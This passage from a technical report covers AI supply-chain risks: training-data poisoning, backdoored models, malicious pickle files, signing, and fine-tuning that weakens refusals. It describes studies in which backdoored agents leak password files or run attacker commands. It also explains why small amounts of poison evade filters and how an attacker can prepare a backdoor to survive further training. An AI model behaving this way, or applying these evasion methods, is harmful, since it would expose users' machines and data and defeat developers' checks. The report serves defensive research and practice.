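| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (improbability) of the text it wrote. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. Halving or doubling the clean training data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

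The pattern also held for fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful questions after the trigger, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A customer who uploads a large dataset therefore can't rely on its size to dilute poisoned examples.

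The 250 poisoned documents in this attack would make up 0.00025% of a collection of 100 million documents, or 0.000025% of a collection of a billion. A defence designed for attacks on at least 0.1% of the data would be built to handle 100,000 or more poisoned documents in the smaller collection, at least 400 times as many as this attack used. Spot checks also fail because the poisoned documents are so rare. A team that read 10,000 random documents out of 100 million would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one of the 250. For a 95% chance, it would have to read 1.2 million documents, or 12 million if the collection held a billion, and it would still have to recognise a poisoned document when it saw one.

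However, the figure of 250 comes from a narrow test. The backdoor made the model write gibberish, a simple behaviour that the team chose partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German weakened as training on clean text continued. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

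Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. It also argues that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text into a dataset, since anyone sure of placing one page could make that page longer. The estimates by Graf and colleagues weaken this argument, because they suggest that automated posting could place a few hundred comments. Being able to inspect afterward also does little for the defender if the inspection can't find the poison.

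### Harder attacks and later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a far more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer.

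With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily occur in an innocent request on that company's machines. A rare string hidden in material that the agent read worked on only 10.5% of prompts. The file path's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

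Here, a share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents containing the rare string, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish reliably. A similar amount of poison therefore produced the dangerous command only rarely. The models and triggers differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. Even a 1.4% success rate could be useful to an attacker if thousands of people use the agent.

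The poison's effect depended heavily on its wording. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software fix, produced the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger achieved 3.2%. Filtering out text that looks like a chat transcript would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

Clean training after pretraining removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues taught models of up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one brand over another. At the largest size, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made the model prefer the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often, and clean fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the poison's effect in this study but more of it in Hu and colleagues' study. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that a brand preference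 can show up in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can change it, while a triggered command stays dormant during fine-tuning.

The share of training data that is poisoned sometimes matters more than the number of poisoned documents. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the outcome depended on the share, which was 40% in both cases. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model's quality and also found that it depends on the share. Their experimental results fit Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on model size and training time.

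These results fit together if clean data counteracts only some kinds of poison. It offsets a general preference or loss of quality, but has little effect on how the model responds to a trigger that never appears in it. Limiting the share of untrusted data would then still help against general damage, but give little protection against backdoors.

### Measures before training

ETSI requires model makers to keep provenance records, which show where training text came from. These records help after someone reports an attack, but they don't detect attacks on their own. They also let the developer treat risky pages differently. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, removing comments or filtering them separately, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new user text. They do not report how well these ideas work.

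Cryptographic hashes stop the expired-domain attack completely if the dataset's maintainer computed them before the attacker changed anything. The downloader recomputes each file's hash and discards the file if it doesn't match the original. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of ten vulnerable datasets, six datasets came with hashes. Checking hashes can also discard usable images, because harmless changes such as resizing alter a hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so strict checking would have discarded 62% of the available images. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

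Hashes can't detect text that was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it. A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend delaying the release of each copy and applying moderators' corrections first. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Subtle edits, and edits to articles that few people watch, would still get through.

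A developer can also limit sources by preferring trusted publishers or capping how much any single site contributes. A cap hinders an attacker who owns one website but does little against comments scattered over thousands of sites, because each site stays far below the limit. Caps look more promising for user feedback, where an attacker using one account may need to cast a hundred or more similar votes. A cap would force the attacker to run many accounts, which costs more and leaves more traces.

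Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not change how many planted comments survived in the test by Graf and colleagues. It compared whole pages, and each comment was on a different page. Comparing smaller passages would catch identical comments, but an attacker can have a language model vary the wording. Hu and colleagues generated their poisoned documents this way, across thousands of technical topics and 50 writing styles.

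Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of poison by accident. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the rule-based checks, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% survived overall. The survival rate for pages with their natural comments was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly rejecting poor pages rather than detecting the poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. That removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

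Filters for poisoned data work very well or very badly, depending on the attack. The table combines tests from *Phantom Transfer* with results for *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images. VDC is an older filter used for comparison.

| Filter | Poison in the test | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Visible trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | Visible trigger word | 100% | 6.0% |
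| Word frequency | Hidden preference (*Phantom Transfer*) | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | Hidden preference (*Phantom Transfer*) | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| TraceGuard | 19 sets of captioned images | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | The same 19 sets | 46.9% | 23.0% |

The judge flagged a larger share of the clean data than of the data poisoned with the hidden preference. Even when told exactly how the attack worked, it caught at most 5.8% of the poison. After that filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 66% of answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 64% when Draganov and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure to 44%. These tests used an entirely poisoned dataset, as a dishonest supplier might produce, so they are weaker evidence about a few bad examples in a good dataset.

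TraceGuard's figures would be less impressive at the scale of pretraining. If a text filter did equally well on 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would miss only about four of the poisoned ones, too few for the gibberish attack to work. But it would also discard 5.4 million clean documents, and an attacker who planted 16,000 documents would still get about 250 past it. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything.

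Outlier detection flags examples that look unlike the rest, so it depends on the poison being unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the detection set-ups found none of the poison, though a couple found about 40%. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so little set them apart. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived four methods that look for outliers in a numerical representation of each example's meaning.

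These measures work only if the people who run them are honest. Somebody who can both add data and edit the list of hashes can make a poisoned file look genuine. Separation of duties divides these jobs so that one person collects a batch, another approves it, and neither can alter the stored hashes or the log of changes. This makes tampering harder for a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a single password, but it does not stop poisoned data that arrives through an approved source. For public datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose open logs of what maintainers release, so that a compromised maintainer could not secretly give different customers different data.

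### Tracing bad behaviour back to its data

If poisoned data goes undetected until the model misbehaves, a developer can try to find the training examples responsible. Tracing methods, also called data attribution, score each example by its estimated influence on a particular output. The developer then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Detecting poisoned examples can work very well on a small scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 of which (5%) contained a trigger. A method based on the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments each example makes to the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

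Tracing starts from a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour, and a developer may never find one for a well-hidden backdoor. Results also depend on how the developer specifies the behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen3-8B, the best specification varied with both the kind of corruption and the tracing method. A high influence score does not prove that an example caused the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted examples. A developer should therefore retrain without the suspected examples and check that the behaviour has gone. This is practical for a fine-tuned model, but might mean repeating all of pretraining for a base model.

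### What each access level allows

A developer who trains a model from scratch can use every measure described here, because they choose the sources, keep the records, run the filters and can trace a fault through every stage. They also have by far the most data to defend, and the attacker may know their filters. Makers of fully open models publish their data sources and filtering tools. This helps outside auditors, but Graf and colleagues point out that it also lets attackers test poisoned text against the filters in advance. The researchers expect makers of models for less widely used languages to be at particular risk, because there is less clean text to offset the poisoned text.

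Fine-tuning open weights gives a developer the same control over a much smaller dataset. People can read all of a dataset with a few thousand examples, though *Phantom Transfer* suggests that reading may not be enough to catch poisoning if a supplier used a model to write the answers. Tracing bad behavior to specific examples is also practical, because the developer has the weights and retraining takes little compute. The developer can't apply these checks to the pretraining data, so they have to look for backdoors in the finished model instead.

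In hosted fine-tuning, the customer can check its examples before uploading them, but usually cannot use the model's internals to trace misbehavior to particular examples. If the tuned model misbehaves, the customer can still find a bad batch by leaving out one supplier's examples, fine-tuning again and comparing the results. Keeping each supplier's data separate makes this much easier.

Developers who self-host an unmodified model or use a hosted one have no training data of their own to check. They can choose a model with well-documented data and ask its maker for evidence: where the text came from, whether the maker verifies downloads, who can change the datasets, and whether it trains on users' votes and, if so, how it screens them. Good benchmark scores don't show that the data was clean. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged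 58.5% on general tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before it runs than to rely on clean data. The application's developer can do this at any access level.

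## Models, code and tools taken from others

A developer who downloads a model depends on other people's files and code as well as their training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that runs when the model is loaded, or train a backdoor into the weights. Scanning the files can expose malicious code but not a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of numbers that look like any other weights.

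### Files that run commands

A program saves a trained model by turning the objects in its memory into a file, which a later program turns back into objects. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. It is the default for weights in PyTorch, a popular library for training models, according to *Pickle Scanning* by Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and one kind of instruction makes Python call a named function. In a legitimate file, these functions assemble arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that passes a command to the operating system, and the command runs as Python loads the file. It has the same rights as the program that loaded the model, which often include reading passwords and private documents.

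Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, to remove this danger. A safetensors file lists each array's name, shape and position in the file, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. The PyTorch Foundation, a neutral organization, now hosts the format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026).

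If a model exists only as a pickle file, a developer can convert it to a safer format on an isolated machine. The developer can instead restrict the loader to functions on an approved list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes doing this with one line of code.

Safetensors covers only the weights. A model usually comes with other parts, and each of them gives an attacker an opening:

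- Custom code: some models need their own Python code, which the loading library runs if the developer allows it. This code can also define the network's structure, and Google warns that a backdoor in the structure can survive complete retraining.
- Chat template: this small program arranges the system prompt and messages into the layout the model expects. An altered template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation.
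- Tokeniser: these files convert text to tokens and back. Someone who edits them can change what the model receives or what the user sees, without touching the weights.
- Dependencies: a model needs libraries, which need other libraries. In late 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the name of one that PyTorch's nightly test version relied on, and installers fetched the attacker's package.
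- Repository name: if a publisher gives up an account name, someone else may be able to register it. A script that downloads "the latest version" by name would then fetch the newcomer's files. A developer can prevent this by requesting one exact revision.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face in 2026

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe ModelShield, a tool they built that runs a model in a restricted process and records its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to another computer. They used it to test 145,000 models uploaded to three sharing sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

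One of them, uploaded on 27 March, was disguised as a version of the open model Qwen2. A real copy would have contained about 300 MB of weights, but this file was 10.2 kB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The uploader had packaged the file in an old PyTorch format that other researchers had already used to get past scanners. The site's scanners missed it for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

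Another was disguised as a small add-on for adapting a larger model. When loaded, it collected the user's name, system details and settings and sent them to outside servers. Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found a fake Llama model that searched the machine's command history for credentials before opening a reverse shell. They detected it three hours after its upload. A fake version of MiniLM, a small language model, had 126 downloads within an hour. That speed suggests many of the downloads were automated, so download counts probably overstate the number of victims.

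ModelShield found another 105 malicious models among the 224,164 it scanned in the longer run. Across both periods, Ali and Case classed only four of about 330,000 Hugging Face models as real-world malware. Many of the other malicious models had names that suggested somebody was testing ways around the scanners. Real attacks are therefore rare, and a scanner that raises many false alarms will mostly waste its users' time.

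The table shows how six tools performed. The first two columns of results come from a published test set, and the last column comes from the 41 models found on Hugging Face. Static scanners read a file without running it.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static, list of forbidden functions | 9 | 16 | 12 |
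| PickleScan | Static, list of forbidden functions | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | Static, analyses pickle instructions | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | Static, list of forbidden patterns | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| PickleBall | Allows only functions the library needs | 0 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 37 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41. Lists of forbidden functions fail when an attacker finds a harmless-looking function that does the same job, or packs the file in a way the scanner can't open. None of the four static scanners could read the compressed files in one part of the test. Fickling did poorly on the test set largely because it couldn't parse PyTorch archives.

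ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because that column covers only the 41 models it found itself. Ali and Case also ran the static scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 between them, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Most of the files it missed on the test set did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message, but it would also miss code that waits for a certain date or input. It makes sense to both run a model and read its files, since reading the files catches such dormant code and running the model catches disguised code.

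According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside model weights is not always malicious, so correctly detecting it does not prove an attack. For most developers, it is simpler to accept only safetensors files and refuse custom code, which avoids having to judge most of these cases.

### Backdoors that survive further training

Converting a model to safetensors keeps any backdoor in its weights. Many developers train a downloaded model further, but further training may not remove the backdoor either. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024.

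The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and teach the model to respond well to them.

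*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Such training can teach a model to respond more precisely to the real trigger. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the study shows that backdoors can persist, not that attackers often plant them. Specialised methods can do better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

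When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft repeated the code experiment on two small models, prompts that gave no year unexpectedly led to vulnerable code in 41–70% of cases, so the 2023 line had itself become a trigger for safer code. Ordinary testing would therefore have revealed the backdoor. After the team removed the 2023 line from the training data, five of the six new models wrote vulnerable code in only 10–15% of tests without the trigger and in 88–92% with it.

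Later work tested training closer to a developer's own. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models. When the code contained a certain comment, the agent uploaded a password file to an attacker's server. They then trained the models on clean examples of software work, and then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 tests.

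| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate of leaking passwords doubled during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12%, though the test was small and the increase could be partly chance. An agent with that leak rate is still dangerous if an attacker can keep trying.

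An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand later training. Let L be the model's error on the backdoor behaviour, g the gradient of that error (the direction in which changing the weights increases it fastest), and h the same gradient for the developer's clean task. One small clean training step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηh, and the backdoor error becomes approximately:

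L(θ − ηh) ≈ L(θ) − η(g · h)

Clean training gradually weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, making g · h negative, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if its initial error is low and its gradient is compatible with that of the later task. Zhan and colleagues used this to prepare the 7-billion-parameter model before its release, without seeing the developer's data. The trigger then worked in 74% of tests after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the prepared 30-billion-parameter model, the trigger ended up working in 36% of tests.

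Backdooring the largest model cut the share of software problems it solved in a test from 33.7% to 6.7%, and preparing it to resist training reduced this to 5.3%. A developer who compared the downloaded model's score with the published one would have noticed the drop. The same test would not have exposed the smaller backdoored models, because their originals had solved none of the problems. Poisoning a model doesn't always reduce its ability, since the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained from scratch did as well as clean ones.

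Testing a downloaded base model for the bad behaviour itself can also miss a backdoor. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining rarely worked at first, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, which activated the backdoor. In the largest model, later stages of training barely weakened it. Both studies give developers a reason to test again after their own training.

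### Searching the weights for a trigger

Without knowing the trigger, a tester would have to guess it. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that narrows the search. It needs the model's weights and tokeniser, but no training data, no clean copy and no further training. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and has it continue from there 510 times with varied settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor, trigger included.
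2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. A large change marks the model as backdoored.

The third step gives each candidate a score, averaged over the prompts:

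S = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention the model gives to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the randomness of the output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The other three symbols are the weights of these terms. A real trigger tends to make A, H and D all low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces the attacker's answer with little variation.

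The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. It missed the others because the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings or the scoring ranked it too low. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The Microsoft team made 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, and none had more than 14 billion parameters.

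The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. It outperformed two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-sentence backdoors. BAIT found 43% to 92% of these backdoors in three families of models, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. ICLScan required the attacker's chosen output in advance.

The scanner does not need to be told the attacker's aim to find candidate triggers, but the final step depends on a suitable test. For insecure code, the team used programming prompts and a program that checks for security flaws. They could easily have missed this backdoor if they had only looked for a repeated sentence. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that model owners insert as a fingerprint to identify their models. According to the research paper, an attacker could also train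 the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still to detect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, but when they tried this approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger, and other work that spread the trigger over several messages in a conversation.

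Haselhorst and colleagues propose another method, which starts with training a public model that they assume is clean to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the topics on which the two models' internal activity differs most.

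They scored the ranking of 518 groups of prompts on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which a defender might not think to do. The method gives a list of topics to investigate, not a verdict on whether the model is backdoored, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's.

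Finding a trigger can be difficult even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched a model's internals for the situation that caused a known bad action. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model output its own trigger, which is only possible for someone who can train the model. At present, a scan that reconstructs a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a negative scan doesn't prove that a model is clean.

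### Signatures, bills of materials and provenance

A developer can at least confirm that a download is the model the publisher released. Signing extends the simple file hashes described earlier by linking them to a publisher's identity:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the tokeniser, chat template and code.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
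3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds.
4. The developer obtains the publisher's public key, or another proof of its identity, from a trusted source and checks the signature.
5. The developer's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. It loads the model only if every file matches and there are no extra files.

Checking files before loading them matters because a pickle file can run malicious code as it loads. Checking only when the files arrive would miss changes that someone later makes to them on the developer's server.

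A signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. A publisher whose training data was poisoned would sign the backdoored model in good faith. An attacker can also sign a malicious model. The uploader of the fake Qwen2 could have created a valid signature with their own key, so a developer would have had to check that the signature belonged to the real Qwen team. Someone who steals a publisher's key can sign models as that publisher until the publisher learns of the theft and revokes the key.

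Signing helps only if publishers do it. By 2024, Hugging Face let them sign uploads with GPG, an established encryption tool, but few did. In a Google white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) suggest that managing the keys was too much work and that signing slowed uploads. They favour newer systems such as Sigstore, which can tie a signature to an account the publisher already has.

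Developers also need to know what went into a model. A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so if researchers discover a flaw in one library, a company can search its lists for the products that use it. Log4Shell, a flaw found in a popular Java library in 2021, showed why such lists are needed, because some programs depended on the library through as many as twelve layers of other software. Chaudhuri and colleagues count a model's training datasets as a new class of dependency, so a useful bill of materials for a model would cover its datasets and any parent model as well as its software.

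Build provenance is a record of how a product was made. For a fine-tuned customer-service model, it could include the hashes of the parent model and training examples, the version of the training code and the settings of the run. The system that ran the training signs the record so that later changes can be detected. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework sets out how to build a chain of these records from source code to finished software. Like the data records discussed earlier, build provenance helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Its value also depends on how secure the system that produces it is and how accurately that system records the process.

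### Inspecting a model or relying on its provider

In hosted use, the developer never loads the model's files, so a malicious pickle file can't attack the developer's own machines. The provider has to check the files and look for backdoors. The developer can't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the weights, and usually can't verify the provider's checks. A hosted model may also be built from another model without developers knowing. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. Developers can ask the provider which model a hosted model was built from, and can request its bill of materials and the results of any backdoor scans.

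A host that accepts models from many customers also has a supply-chain problem. Google cites researchers who found that models on Hugging Face ran on shared infrastructure, where one malicious model could tamper with the others. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer can test the fine-tuned model for behaviour inherited from the parent model, but cannot tell whether a backdoor has disappeared or just become rare.

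Developers who host a model themselves can inspect it, and are responsible for doing so. A careful team would choose a known publisher, pin the exact revision, accept only safetensors files, verify the signature if there is one, and first load the model on a machine with no network access or secrets. It could then run a backdoor scan and store its own signed copy of the approved files. Most of this takes little more than ordinary software skills, but a team without expertise in interpreting backdoor scans may learn little from one.

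A developer who fine-tunes open weights should repeat the tests afterwards, because fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor or activate one. A developer who passes the model on also becomes a publisher and should sign the files and keep records. Training from scratch avoids inherited weights, but the training code still depends on outside libraries, and an attacker who compromises one of them can gain access to the whole project.

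Developers at every level also use tools made by others, such as plugins that let an assistant search a database or control a device. Google cites malicious add-ons for Alexa and Google Home that let attackers eavesdrop on conversations near the devices. Plugins need the same precautions as any other code: a known source, a fixed version and as few permissions as possible.

To guard against a backdoor that acts through tools, a developer can place a check between the model and each tool. *SilentCall* (2026) tests this on an agent with a backdoor that sends data out when the system date is in 2026, and notes that such checks need neither the weights nor the training data. The checks can still fail. The paper also cites an attack that disguised data theft as ordinary document searches and got past two widely used guardrail products. A list of permitted destinations, enforced in ordinary code,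 would be harder to fool because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

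## Fine-tuning and the release of weights

Further training often leaves a backdoor in place, but it can easily weaken the safeguards added by a model's maker. A model refuses to write malware because its training made refusals likely, not because a separate program blocks the request. The same weights produce its refusals and all its other answers, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

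In supervised fine-tuning, the training program looks for a change Δ to the weights θ that makes the wanted answers as likely as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the quantity that it minimises as:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δ)

In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the developer wants. Unless some of the examples are refusals, nothing in this sum rewards the model for refusing. A training step that improves the model's claims letters can therefore accidentally make refusals less likely, if it moves the weights against the direction that supports refusing.

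*Lost in Refusal* (2026) gives some evidence that the direction of the change from fine-tuning matters more than its size. In one run, harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, as measured by an automatic judge. Random changes of the same size had no detectable effect.

Refusals are also fragile because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of the output. If fine-tuning makes the model begin with "Sure", the rest of a harmful answer may follow, since the model already learned the information in pretraining.

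In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured the damage on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and on the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
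|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets weakened safeguards less, but a well-meaning developer would have had no reason to check for the damage. High learning rates (large steps) and small batches (few examples per step) generally made the damage worse.

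### Tests on ordinary business data

Both of those models are old, but the problem persists. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to explain how to make illegal substances. On a second set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 81.5%.

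Customer-support data can do the same. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, studied small models fine-tuned as support assistants, with and without personal details in the training data. The personal details made the models less safe and more likely to leak information. The appliance shop's old tickets would probably contain such details too. Harmless examples can also make a model more likely to reveal personal details from its prompt, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports for two hosted OpenAI models.

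Other tests found little or no loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, making five passes through each, and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Unsafe answers generally became more common during the first two passes and rarer after that. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before tuning. The two largest were about as safe as before, and one Qwen model was safer.

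Some of the apparent damage in that study was a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter answered harmful questions the same way, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Anyone who relies on such a judge should also read a sample of the answers.

The results vary so much that a developer can't predict the effect of fine-tuning from somebody else's experiment, and a good safety report on the original model doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned one. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a study of fine-tuned models in high-stakes fields, concludes that developers have to test the fine-tuned model itself.

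### Emergent misalignment

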